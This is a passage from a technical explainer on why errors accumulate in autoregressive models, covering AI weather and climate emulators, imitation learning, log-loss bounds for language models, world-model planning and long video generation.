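SOFT reduced the error by 14% around Taiwan and 9% in Europe, which supports the idea that unfamiliar input accounts for part of the long-range error. Around Taiwan, however, random noise alone achieved about four-fifths of SOFT's improvement, so a general tolerance for imperfect input may matter more there than familiarity with the model's own mistakes. In Europe, noise achieved only about two-fifths of SOFT's improvement, and the replay buffer beat SOFT.

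Another possible explanation is that SOFT lowers the error by making forecasts smoother. The FID after 168 hours fell from 1.105 to 0.737 around Taiwan, which suggests that the forecasts became more realistic, at least as Aurora's encoder represents them. (The study's hour-by-hour temperature errors also end at 2.61 degrees, so they probably describe the model after SOFT, not the original.)

The comparison with rollout training is weak, because those rollouts had only two steps, whereas ECMWF trains AIFS on up to 12. All the tests used regional grids and weather from a single year, 2023. Over a week, weather also moves in from outside the grid, and training on the model's own output cannot supply that missing information. Applying SOFT after replay-buffer training made forecasts of one of the four variables, the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, 2.9% worse. SOFT also reduced the temperature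 error of a rebuilt version of Pangu-Weather, another weather model, but only from 29.4 to 27.9 degrees, which is still too large for a useful forecast.

One-shot forecasts avoid the problem, and in the Taiwan tests they did much better than rollouts. But when Nguyen and colleagues made 12 comparisons of the two methods on electricity and weather data, rollouts did as well or better in seven. One reason may be that a one-shot model has to learn a harder relation, between the present and the distant future.

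### When longer sequences do no harm

The εT² bound takes the error rate ε as given. In practice, ε depends on the training data, and longer sequences can reduce it by providing more evidence.

Language models usually train with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the real next token. Adding this up over a sequence gives minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. Training therefore looks for the model that makes the training sequences most probable. Foster and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can avoid error growth entirely, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, explain. Suppose that training chooses among M possible models, one of which is exactly right, and has n sequences to learn from. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

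D² ≤ 2·ln(M/δ)/n

D is the Hellinger distance between the model's distribution over whole sequences and the true one, and it is zero when they are identical. If a user scores each output from 0 to 1, the model's average score falls short of the true distribution's by at most D. With a million models, a million sequences and δ = 0.01, D is at most 0.006. The formula doesn't include sequence length, so the limit is the same for 100 tokens as for 10,000.

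When the same parameters apply throughout a sequence, a model that is slightly wrong at every token is easier to detect over 10,000 tokens than over 100, and training can reject it. In the tasks used in Rajaraman and colleagues' proof, the right action in one state can be unrelated to the right action in another, so examples from one part of a task teach the learner nothing about the rest. The two results also measure error differently. The score here is at most 1 for a whole sequence, whereas Ross and Bagnell's measure can reach 1 at every step.

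The guarantee fails if none of the available models is exactly right. Suppose documents are 1,000 tokens long. Model A matches real text except on a topic that appears in one document in 10,000, where its log loss per token is 2 higher than the true distribution's. Model B is slightly wrong everywhere, with a log loss 0.0001 too high per token. The average excess loss per document is 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, so training picks B. Yet A writes 9,999 out of 10,000 documents correctly, while B's small errors build up in every document.

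Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in some cases the best available model has a D² of at most ε² from the truth, but log-loss training chooses one whose D² grows in proportion to ε²T until it nears its maximum. Any loss that adds up a separate term for each token has the same problem. Another statistical method avoids the growth but takes too much computation to be practical. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can remove the dependence on length for a simple family of models.

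Language models probably belong in this second category, since no model is likely to represent exactly how people produced all the text on the internet. But the theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't predict how much error any particular language model will accumulate.

### Continuous actions

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so the chance of matching the expert's angle exactly is practically zero. If ε is the chance of not matching it, then ε is practically 1 and the bound min(T, εT²) is just T, which is too loose to be useful. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) instead measures the size of the error and finds that it can grow exponentially even in a stable system.

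For example, suppose a vehicle left alone keeps 0.8 of its distance from the centre line at each step. The expert always starts exactly on the line, so it never has to correct anything. A learner could learn to respond to a deviation x by adding another 0.4x. This rule fits every demonstration perfectly, because x was always zero. In use, however, a deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, so 1 centimetre becomes 38 centimetres after 20 steps.

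Here the learner could do nothing and let the vehicle return to the line. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which that doesn't work. The demonstrations fit two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the response that stabilises one system destabilises the other. Both systems would be stable if the learner did nothing, but then it wouldn't be imitating the expert. For any learner that produces a smooth, deterministic policy, the error in use can exceed the error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the system is unstable without control, no method can rule out this exponential growth from demonstrations alone. Behaviour cloning can succeed, though, if the demonstrations vary enough to show how the expert handles small deviations.

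In a simulation of one of these stable tasks, a policy of doing nothing made larger errors at first than the learned policies, but its errors didn't build up, and it ended up doing better than all of them.

Robot programmers often use action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before observing the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable by itself. During a chunk, the policy can't react wrongly to its own deviation, and the system's stability has time to shrink it. Less frequent outside feedback about the state can therefore help when the policy responds to that feedback badly. Many robots meet the stability condition because a separate,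 fast controller keeps the arm close to the position the policy outputs.

If the system isn't stable by itself, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, and the recording shows how the expert responds. Like DAgger, this gives the learner expert actions for states off the usual route, but the expert supplies them in advance, without having to watch the learner. In simulations of a running robot called HalfCheetah, enough noise worked about as well as more complicated methods with repeated rounds. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse than noise, because poor early policies took the robot into states that were little use for training.

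### Testing a driving program

Developers can test a driving program by replaying a recorded drive and comparing the program's steering with the human driver's. They call this an open-loop test because the program's commands never reach the car. The program receives only real images, just as a model receives only real data under teacher forcing. In a closed-loop test, the commands move a real or simulated car and so affect which images the program receives next.

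A replay can give the same score to a safe program and a dangerous one. Suppose two programs both steer 2 centimetres too far left at each step when the car is centred. The first also corrects a tenth of any offset from the centre, while the second ignores offsets. In a replay of a well-centred drive, both are wrong by 2 centimetres at every step. In a closed-loop test, the first settles about 20 centimetres from the centre, but the second is 2 metres off after 100 steps and has probably left its lane. A third program, with a bias of 3 centimetres and the same correction as the first, would score worse than the second in the replay but settle about 30 centimetres from the centre in the closed-loop test.

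Adding more recordings of good driving may not solve this. It didn't in the kart experiment, although that experiment tested a simple policy in 2011, and its failure rate isn't evidence of how often today's driving programs fail. A closed-loop test can expose the weakness if it is realistic. If simulated cars brake more readily than real drivers do, a program that relies on other cars to brake can pass the test and still cause a crash on the road.

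## What happens when an AI weather model runs for weeks or years?

Developers score AI weather models mainly on forecasts of up to about two weeks. By then most of the error has stopped growing. A longer run could still produce realistic weather for the time of year, but many models fail to do so. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) started nine models from the weather of 1 January 2021 and ran them for two simulated years, or 2,920 six-hour steps. They compared the results with ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather from which all nine models had learned. ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model.

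### Blow-up, drift and loss of seasonality

One of the three ways the runs failed was a blow-up, in which the highest or lowest value of some variable anywhere on Earth grows exponentially. Lehmann and colleagues date its start to the first 30-day window in which the logarithm of that value follows a nearly straight line.

A model loses seasonality when its largest weather patterns no longer fit the time of year. The test splits each map into waves of different lengths and measures the energy, or strength, of those longer than 5,000 km. For each calendar day, it calculates the gap between the highest and lowest energy in ERA5 from 1990 to 2019. A model fails if its wave energy differs from the real value by more than this gap for at least 45 days in a row.

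Drift is a gradual departure from realistic values without exponential growth. The study has no separate numerical test for drift, so it shows up only in the plots or, once it is large enough, as a loss of seasonality.

The table gives the day the first of up to nine variables blew up and the day near-ground temperature lost its seasonality. A dash means that the model did not fail that test within two years.

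| Model | First blow-up (day) | Temperature loses seasonality (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | – | – |
| SFNO | – | – |
| DLESyM | – | – |
| Pangu-Weather | – | 181 |
| GraphCast | 274 | 228 |
| GenCast | 71 | 96 |
| AIFS | 16 | 599 |
| FuXi | 10 | 185 |
| FourCastNet | 8 | 60 |

All four of FourCastNet's variables blew up within nine days. Pangu-Weather's values stayed finite for the full two years but settled into a global state that no longer changed with the seasons. Aurora and SFNO followed the real seasonal cycle closely but were weakest on humidity at the 100-hectopascal level, about 16 km up. Although the main results show no failure there, in repeat runs from five starting times this humidity lost its seasonality after an average of 311 days in Aurora and 391 days in SFNO.

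A blow-up can be confined to a small area. Six of the nine AIFS variables never blew up, and the model's planet-sized patterns followed the seasons for more than a year after the first variable blew up. A two-year run is far longer than the 72-hour rollouts in AIFS's training.

Neither size nor general design explains the results. FuXi was the largest model, with 4.7 billion parameters, and DLESyM the smallest, with 3.5 million. Aurora, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all use the same kind of neural network, a 3D Swin Transformer, yet each has a different result in the table.

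### How a small pattern takes over the forecast

In GraphCast and AIFS, the excess energy appeared first in the smallest patterns and then spread to medium-sized ones. Suppose a model strengthens a small false pattern by 5% at every six-hour step, starting from a ten-thousandth of the strength of normal weather. After ten days the pattern is seven times its original strength but still far too weak to affect a forecast score. After 60 days it is 12 times as strong as normal weather. A model can therefore do very well in the usual tests and still become unstable two months later.

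Training may do little to prevent this. Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns more accurately than fine ones, a tendency called spectral bias. Fine patterns also hold little of the atmosphere's energy, so mistakes in them barely change the training score. Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh identified spectral bias as the root cause of unstable rollouts, but Lehmann and colleagues point out that the three demonstrated their remedy only on a coarse 2-degree grid with daily steps.

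Lehmann and colleagues then added random noise to the starting weather, as strong as each variable's normal variation. Aurora and SFNO removed the noise over the following steps and then produced realistic weather. Pangu-Weather also reduced the noise, but its maps became unrealistic. GraphCast's error grew exponentially. When a picture of a cat replaced the starting weather, Aurora was producing plausible maps for the season after about 50 steps.

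Removing noise doesn't bring back the original forecast. The gap between a noisy run and a clean one first shrank and then widened, because the two runs developed different weather. Aurora's maps were about as far from the most similar day in its training data as from the second most similar, so it wasn't replaying weather from that data.

These tests show that stability and noise removal often go together, but not that one causes the other. DLESyM is an exception, because it quickly amplified the noise but still ran stably for two years. *Thermalizer* (Pedersen, Zanna and Bruna, 2025) provides better evidence of a cause. It took unstable models of turbulent fluids and, without changing them, added a separate network that cleaned up their output during the run. This network had been trained to remove noise from typical states of the fluid. With it, the models stayed stable about ten times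 as long or more, and some runs reached 100,000 steps.

Removing noise can also erase real weather. At the end of the two-year run, Aurora's 500-hectopascal humidity maps had only about a tenth as much energy in patterns smaller than 250 km as real humidity does. Most such blurring, in Aurora and the other stable models, was already present in single-step forecasts.

### The calendar as an anchor

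Many weather models receive the date as an input at every step. To test how much this matters, Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora and AIFS the real weather of 1 January 2021 but set the date to 1 June. Within days, the predicted temperatures in East Asia were following the June seasonal cycle instead of the winter one. When the date stayed fixed throughout the run, the seasons disappeared.

The date is correct information from outside the model, but it isn't outside feedback about the weather because it doesn't depend on what the weather does. It can keep a run in the right season without correcting the positions of individual storms. A wrong date likewise pulls a good starting state towards the wrong season.

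Giving a model the date doesn't prevent blow-ups either. AIFS receives the date and still blew up, while Pangu-Weather stayed finite without it. Lehmann and colleagues also trained a small version of Aurora without the date, and it ran stably for four years but had no seasons. Versions of the same size that received the date kept their seasons, but a smaller one, with 21 million parameters instead of 113 million, lost the realistic seasonal cycle even with the date.

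### The multi-scale butterfly effect

There may be a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, even with a perfect model and very accurate observations. A very small initial error affects only small features, such as individual clouds, and errors in small features grow much faster than errors in large ones. The formula for the prediction horizon has no such limit, because in it each tenfold cut in the initial error adds the same number of days to a forecast.

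For example, suppose an error takes four days to spread from features of one size to features twice as large, and that this time halves whenever the starting size halves. An error that starts at the first size reaches the largest features after 4 days, and errors that start at a half, a quarter and an eighth of that size reach them after 6, 7 and 7.5 days. However small the starting size, the error reaches the largest features in less than eight days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz analysed this limit in 1969. Researchers now often call it the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos, in which small errors grow at the same rate whatever their size.

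To look for the butterfly effect, researchers run one model many times from slightly different starting states and measure how fast the winds in the runs spread apart. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on several AI models and two physics-based ones in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. The smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in the physics-based models, but in the AI models they grew only as fast as large ones. The AI models were still chaotic, but they lacked the butterfly effect.

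For larger initial differences, the two kinds of model behaved alike. The missing effect therefore matters less for forecasts that start with ordinary observation errors than for studies of how predictable the atmosphere could ever be. If an AI model's forecasts keep improving as its starting error shrinks towards zero, the real atmosphere may not behave the same way.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing effect to coarse-graining, meaning the training data leave out small features, fast changes and some variables. ERA5 comes from a model with a grid spacing of about 31 km, so it contains no individual clouds. An AI model can learn the average effect of clouds on large weather systems without representing the clouds, so it avoids the rapid error growth they cause.

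The same explanation fits another of their results. They trained a network to predict yesterday's weather from today's, and by repeating the step it made skilful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days ahead for a matching forecast model. Predicting the atmosphere's past should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase differences. Similarly, a cup of coffee at room temperature could have been at almost any temperature hours ago, and calculating that earlier temperature from the current one would turn a tiny measurement error into a huge one. In the atmosphere, such errors grow fastest in the smallest features, which coarse training data leave out.

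### Shorter steps and shorter forecasts

Pangu-Weather consists of four separate networks, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, so time steps can be compared within one family of models. A common way to combine the networks is to take the longest possible steps first, so a 31-hour forecast takes three steps (24 + 6 + 1). Hassanzadeh and colleagues instead ran each network by itself. They counted a forecast as skilful until the correlation between its departures from normal weather and the real ones fell to 0.6. Forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps, but only 2.0 days with 1-hour steps. The smallest initial differences also grew much faster with 1-hour steps, almost as they do in a physics-based model.

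They conclude that hourly data contain more of the atmosphere's fast changes, and that a network trained on them picks up some of the fast error growth. But a network with shorter steps also has more chances to add error. The 24-hour network lost its skill after about nine steps, and the 1-hour network after 48. To match the 24-hour network's accuracy over a day, the 1-hour network would need a one-step error 24 times smaller if the errors all add up in the same direction, or about five times smaller if they are independent. If training didn't make its error that small, its forecasts would get worse sooner even without a butterfly effect.

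The extra steps alone don't easily explain why small differences grew so fast. Two runs of one network from identical states make identical mistakes and never separate, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues confirmed for Pangu-Weather. A constant error at each step cancels out when two runs are compared, so the gap between them depends on how strongly the network amplifies differences in its input. A network can amplify differences because it has learned real physics or because it is becoming unstable. The 1-hour network behaved unrealistically near the poles, and in the smallest patterns the differences between its runs exceeded the level at which they would stop growing in real weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues accept that part of the rapid growth at high latitudes comes from such instabilities, and they don't claim to have found the real butterfly effect in Pangu-Weather.

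Their tests on a simpler system separate the two explanations better. Lorenz 96 is a set of equations in which 8 slow variables, standing for large weather patterns, interact with 256 fast ones. Networks that learned only the slow variables mostly lacked the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small differences, even when their steps were as short as the equation solver's. Networks that learned all the variables did show the effect with the same short steps. Since the number of steps was the same, the missing fast variables must account for the difference.

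The evidence on forecast accuracy is less clear. The network with all the variables and the shortest steps had about seven times the forecast error of the network with only the slow variables and steps ten times as long, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the variables from the effect of step length. Coarse-graining probably explains why AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, but it is still unknown how much of Pangu-Weather's fall from 9.3 to 2.0 days it explains.

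### Models that produce many possible forecasts

A probabilistic weather model uses random numbers to produce many different forecasts from the same starting state. Developers train such models to give a realistic range of outcomes, so one might expect their errors to grow more realistically. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using 50 forecasts from each over five days.

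In all four models, differences between the forecasts spread from smaller to larger patterns, as they should. The models did less well at reproducing the rapid early growth of differences in small patterns, but the test of this was weak. For patterns of about 400 km, the differences in three of the models (AIFS-ENS, FourCastNet 3 and GenCast) were already close to their maximum at the first step, leaving little room for growth. Only NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a physics-based solver for large-scale winds with a neural network for smaller processes, started with much smaller differences. These did not grow as expected, possibly because the model has a coarse grid and filters out fine patterns for stability. The test was also limited to forecasts from a single start date, 26 June 2021.

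Chen and colleagues found a clearer fault in the flow of energy between patterns of different sizes. Over the five days, small patterns lost energy to larger ones in the physics-based ensemble but gained energy in AIFS-ENS and GenCast. Lehmann and colleagues found that GenCast blew up after about 70 days and that AIFS-ENS blew up sooner than the ordinary AIFS. The extra energy in small patterns after five days could be an early sign of these failures, but nobody has yet tested the connection.

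### Why climate emulators can run for centuries

A climate emulator is an AI model that imitates the atmosphere over years or centuries, usually on a coarser grid than a weather model. ACE2 (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) divides the Earth into cells of 1 degree, or about 110 km, compared with about 25 km for most of the weather models above. It can simulate about 1,500 years in a day of computing, and it has stayed stable in runs of 1,000 years, or almost 1.5 million six-hour steps.

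A coarse grid helps prevent blow-ups by leaving out the small patterns in which they begin, but models can run without one for at least a few years. Lehmann and colleagues trained small Aurora models on grids of 0.25 and 1.5 degrees, with steps of 6 or 24 hours, and all of them ran for four years without blowing up. On the finer grid, however, small patterns slowly gained too much energy. The 1.5-degree model with 24-hour steps reproduced the seasonal cycle best.

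Climate emulators also receive outside information as they run. *CAMulator* (Chapman, Schreck and colleagues, 2025), which imitates an American climate model, receives the sea surface temperature and incoming sunlight at every step. Oceans cover most of the planet and exchange heat with the air above them, so prescribed sea temperatures keep pulling the simulated atmosphere back towards a realistic state. They also carry some feedback about the real climate if they are the temperatures observed each year, but not if they repeat the same average year for centuries, in which case they only keep the simulation stable, as the calendar does.

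After each step, CAMulator also corrects its output to obey physical laws:

1. It sets negative amounts of water, wind speed and cloud to zero.
2. It rescales surface pressure so that the total mass of dry air stays the same.
3. It rescales precipitation so that the change in the air's water content matches evaporation minus precipitation.
4. It rescales temperature so that the change in the atmosphere's energy matches the energy that enters and leaves.

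Without such corrections, a tiny loss of air or water at each step could build up over thousands of steps, just as a constant bias does in dead reckoning. But the corrections apply to global totals, so they don't ensure that rain falls in the right place.

How well a model performs over long runs also depends partly on how its final version is chosen. Near the end of training, Chapman and colleagues repeatedly trained CAMulator on 500 more samples, ran it for ten simulated years and compared its average climate with that of the model it imitates. They kept the 50th version, which matched most closely. Weather models chosen for their ten-day forecasts aren't selected this way, and among the small Aurora models, short-term accuracy only moderately predicted how accurate the seasonal cycle was.

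Stability can also depend on the starting state. Lehmann and colleagues report that NeuralGCM ran stably for 40 years from 22 of the 37 starting states its developers tried. One possible reason is that a chaotic model takes a different path from each start, and some paths reach states where the model is unreliable. Pedersen and colleagues describe how a run diverges exponentially once it drifts far enough from familiar states. If the risk of this were the same every year, 22 stable runs out of 37 would imply a risk of about 1.3% a year, and a ten-year run would have an 88% chance of finishing without failure. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a model is stable.

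### Stable but inaccurate

Some models are stable by construction. Massy, Shamekh and colleagues (2026), in *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems*, designed an emulator in which energy can enter only at a limited rate and some of it always drains away. If V is 1 plus the squared size of the state x, they prove that

average of V(next state) ≤ a·V(x) + c, with a < 1

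This inequality has the same form as the error recurrence with a < 1, so V can't keep growing on average, whatever the starting state. But it limits only the size of the state, which can still be far from the truth. Even a model that always output the long-term average would satisfy the inequality.

Massy and colleagues argue that a climate model needs both correct long-run statistics and a correct response to outside changes, such as extra heat. Their emulator responded correctly on Lorenz 96, a system far simpler than the atmosphere. CAMulator did less well when Chapman and colleagues raised the sea temperature by 2 and 4 degrees, beyond anything in its training data. It stayed too cold at high latitudes, probably because its land and sea ice can't respond to the warming.

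Errors can also appear when a model no longer receives sea temperatures from an outside source. *ACE2-NEMO* (2026) connects ACE2 to a physics-based ocean model, so that the sea temperature can change in response to the simulated atmosphere. It reports very stable control runs, but with much stronger surface warming trends than in the reference climate model.

A newer version of ACE2 simulated 1,000 years with the conditions of an average year repeated, and its global water content changed by less than 0.2%, according to *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026). In separate runs with observed sea temperatures, the real global temperature for a year was too often higher than in every simulation, whereas with the older version it was too often lower. Long runs of Aurora, SFNO and DLESyM produced physically plausible hot and cold spells, but none of the three models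 consistently matched how often such spells really occurred.

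## Why do learned simulators and generated videos degrade?

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what follows from an action, such as a turn of the steering wheel. Unlike a weather model, it takes the action as an input along with the current state. It often also predicts a reward, a number that scores the result. A program can test actions in the simulator instead of on a real road. Some world models output a short list of numbers, such as the angles of a robot's joints, and others output video.

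### Why planning makes the error worse

A planner is a program that compares possible courses of action and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. It therefore selects the states that its predictions pass through, whereas nobody selects the states in a weather forecast. The predicted reward may be high because the plan is good or because the model overestimates its reward, and the planner cannot distinguish the two cases.

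Suppose a robot has ten plans, each of which would really earn 100 points. The model's predictions are right on average, but each is off by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten predictions is about 115 on average, so the planner expects 115 points and gets 100. With more plans, the gap widens:

| Plans compared | Average predicted score of the chosen plan | True score |
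|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 106 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 | 100 |
| 100 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 132 | 100 |

The model is equally accurate in every row. A more thorough search simply finds larger errors in the plan's favour.

Here the planner overestimates the plan it picks, but it doesn't pick a worse one, because all the plans are equally good. It starts to choose badly when the model's predictions are less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose ten plans stay in familiar states and are worth 100 points each, with prediction errors of about 2. Ten others lead into unfamiliar states and are worth only 90, with errors of about 20. The highest prediction averages 103 in the first group and 121 in the second, so the planner picks one of the worse plans about 95% of the time. The search therefore steers towards the states where the model is least reliable. Training a policy inside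 a world model has the same effect, because it reinforces actions whose predicted value is too high. Researchers call this model exploitation.

### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, limited the problem by keeping simulated runs short. Their method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), repeats these steps:

1. The policy acts in the real environment, and the program stores the states it reaches.
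2. The program trains a group of neural networks to predict the next state and the reward.
3. Starting from randomly chosen stored states, the program simulates k steps under the current policy, using a randomly chosen network for each step.
4. The program trains the policy on the simulated steps.

Each simulated run starts from a state that really occurred. The runs are short, but the program simulates many of them, which lets it update the policy 20 to 40 times for every real step.

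Very short runs have a drawback. The stored states come from earlier versions of the policy, and the current version may go elsewhere. A longer run gets closer to the states that the current policy would reach, but it also adds more model error. Janner and colleagues put a limit on how far the policy's real total reward can fall below the simulated one. Rearranged, it is

(2r/(1 − γ)) · [ γᵏ·ε_π/(1 − γ) + k·ε_m ]

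Here r is the largest possible reward per step, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The term ε_π measures how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and ε_m is the model's one-step error in the states the new policy reaches. Both run from 0 to 1.

Adding a step to a run of length k lowers the first term in the square brackets by γᵏ·ε_π and raises the second by ε_m, so the extra step is worthwhile only if γᵏ·ε_π is greater than ε_m. For γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.05 and ε_m = 0.04, the best length is 23 steps. If ε_m is 0.05 or more, the best length is zero and the program should not simulate at all. Janner and colleagues first assumed that the model's error could rise by twice the change in the policy, which always gave a best length of zero. They then measured the error and found that it rose more slowly the more data the model had trained on,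 so a sufficiently accurate model justified some simulation.

In tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, MBPO did best when the runs lengthened from 1 to 15 steps during training. Single-step runs kept much of the benefit. Runs of 200 steps did worse, and runs of 500 were too inaccurate for the policy to learn much. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a world model did after 3 million.

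The policy didn't seem to exploit the model. On Hopper, its simulated scores closely matched its real ones, and on other tasks the model tended to underestimate the real score. Janner and colleagues attribute this mainly to the short runs. The group of networks may also have helped, since when one network overrates an action by chance, the others may not. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the simulated runs accordingly.

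### Testing policies in generated video

Some newer projects test policies inside world models that output video. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) generates driving video in real time for closed-loop tests of driving programs. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* describes WorldArena, which evaluated eight general-purpose robot policies inside a video model. A second AI model, which can interpret images, scores each run against a rubric. This is meant to keep errors in the generated video from distorting the scores.

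Even after training ends, when a policy can no longer learn to exploit the simulator, picking the best of eight policies by simulated score tends to favor those the simulator overrates. If all eight were equally good and their scores had errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner's score would be about 14 points too high on average. The automatic judge that assigns the scores can also be wrong. *The Past Frames the Future* warns that a judge that looks at only a few frames may miss brief errors, and it recommends checking automatic scores against human ratings or against videos with deliberately inserted faults.

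### How a small error spoils a video

These video models are mostly diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. An autoregressive video model generates a few frames, called a chunk, and uses them as context for the next chunk.

Suppose a model makes each chunk's colours 2% stronger than the last chunk's and keeps 95% of its fine detail. A viewer would hardly notice the difference between neighbouring chunks, but after 35 chunks the colours are twice as strong as they should be and only 17% of the detail is left. Once the edge of a hand has blurred, the model has to estimate where the fingers are, and later chunks build on that estimate. *On "Error Accumulation" in Causal AR World Models*, a blog post by a video researcher, describes the same progression from lost detail to blur, oversaturation and broken structure, until the picture collapses.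 A model that generates a whole clip at once has some protection because it can use later frames to repair earlier ones, as NVIDIA's *Autoregressive Video Gen* points out.

The blog post gives two reasons why language models degrade less. First, they have trained on so much text, including bad text, that few inputs are really unfamiliar. Second, their output is always a valid token from a fixed vocabulary. If a model gives the right word a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.95, the software will usually still draw that word, and the text then contains no trace of the error. If a video model outputs a brightness of 0.52 instead of 0.50, the next chunk starts from 0.52, so the error carries over.

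Choosing from a fixed list removes only small errors, though. When a model picks a wrong token, the whole error enters the context. In *Adversarial Error Correction for Visual Autoregressive Generation*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied image models that choose discrete tokens, first for a coarse version of the picture and then for finer ones. Small mistakes in the coarse version grew into distortions in the finished image. They added a small network trained to steer each stage towards real images, which improved one model's FID by 16% and increased its parameters by only 3%. Discrete output is therefore only part of the reason that language models degrade less. In video, rounding to a fixed list also loses visual detail.

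### Forgetting the scene and losing picture quality

*Error Analyses of Auto-Regressive Video Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two faults in long videos. In history forgetting, the model loses information about earlier frames. For example, a player in Oasis, an AI-generated game from 2024, could look up at the sky and back down to find a completely different landscape. In temporal degradation, frame quality declines over time.

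They measure forgetting by the conditional mutual information

I(output; past | input)

The missing information is how much the earlier frames would help to predict the next ones, given the frames the model already has as input. Suppose half of all videos show a room with red walls and half a room with blue walls, and the camera then points at the same sky in all of them. A model that receives only the sky frames lacks one bit of information, so it gets the wall colour wrong half the time when the camera returns to the room. Wang and colleagues prove that giving the model more past frames reduces forgetting. More training videos may not help if the model is trained on only short pieces of them. For a simple setting with three yes-or-no variables, the first version of the paper (2025) proves that, for any training method and any amount of data, there is some case in which the error is at least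 s²/2 with a probability of at least one half, where s is the missing information.

For frame quality, the paper limits the KL divergence between generated and real chunks, a measure that is zero when their distributions are identical. If the model has no separate memory of earlier frames, the divergence after K further chunks is at most a constant times

initial error + K × error per chunk

The error per chunk comes from slightly wrong starting noise, an inexact noise-removing network, and too few noise-removal steps. The limit grows linearly, as in dead reckoning, because passing two distributions through the same step can't make them easier to tell apart. Since it is an upper limit, it doesn't prove that quality must fall. It also doesn't measure how bad a video looks, since a faint tint in every frame is enough to make generated video easy to distinguish from real video. In four older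 models, the measured difference between short generated clips and real ones increased over the course of the video. The 2026 version adds that the decline can be predicted from the sum of the per-step errors, without generating the video.

To test memory, Wang and colleagues gave models real frames and actions from DMLab, a maze game, and had them generate the next 16 frames, which should show a place the player had already seen. The model succeeded if the colours of the floor and walls and the pictures on the walls matched. These are the success rates for the best of three designs:

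| Past frames given to the model | Place seen 0–16 frames ago | 16–48 frames ago | 48–112 frames ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| 48 | 44% | 32% | 0% |
| 112 | 48% | 28% | 23% |

The models almost never recalled anything from before the frames they received. Receiving frames did not guarantee recall, since another design scored zero throughout even with 112 of them. In Minecraft tests, recall also failed beyond the memory length.

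Among versions that compressed the past frames, those that recalled more also lost picture quality faster. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model which takes more information from its history also takes more of the noise in it. A red wall stays red only if the model carries its colour forward at full strength, which means a is about 1 in the error recurrence. The model also carries a false tint forward at full strength unless it can distinguish the tint from the real colour. The evidence for this trade-off is a correlation across a few versions of one design.

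### Adding noise to the history

One remedy is to add random noise to the real earlier frames or sounds during training and train the model to predict the clean continuation. The model learns to rely less on fine details of its context, which go wrong first in a rollout. Pasini, Nistal and colleagues (2024) did this for music in *Continuous Autoregressive Models with Noise Augmentation Avoid Error Accumulation*. They also added a little noise during generation, which can hide small errors and make the context look more like the training data. Their model kept its audio quality over long sequences and did substantially better than existing methods.

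Random noise only approximates the model's own mistakes, as with the weather model Aurora. For example, random speckle in a frame looks nothing like a gradual shift in colour towards orange. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) describes training on corrupted real video as only a partial solution to the mismatch between training and use.

### Training on the model's own video

Self Forcing, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a video model on its own output. It works as follows:

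1. The model generates a chunk from noise in a few steps. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* uses two.
2. The software stores the model's internal representation of the finished chunk.
3. The model generates the next chunk from that stored history, and so on to the end of the clip.
4. A training score compares the distribution of the generated videos with that of a "teacher", a video model that has already been trained.
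5. The software adjusts the model's parameters to bring the two distributions closer.

In scheduled sampling, the recorded continuation may not fit a history the model has altered. Self Forcing avoids this problem because it has no recorded continuation to match. If the model has turned a blue car green, a realistic video of a green car can still score well. The teacher learned from real video, but it is never shown what should have happened in this clip, so it can correct unrealistic frames but not a false prediction of what a real car would do.

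Generating whole videos during training takes a lot of memory. *Solaris* (2026), which uses the method for a multiplayer Minecraft simulator, describes one way to use less. In each training round, the software picks a random noise level, stops removing noise from every frame at that level, and estimates the clean frames from there. Over many rounds, the model still trains at every noise level. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) describes another way to save memory, which is to treat the stored history as fixed. Training then improves how each chunk responds to the history before it, but doesn't adjust an early chunk to prevent problems in later ones.

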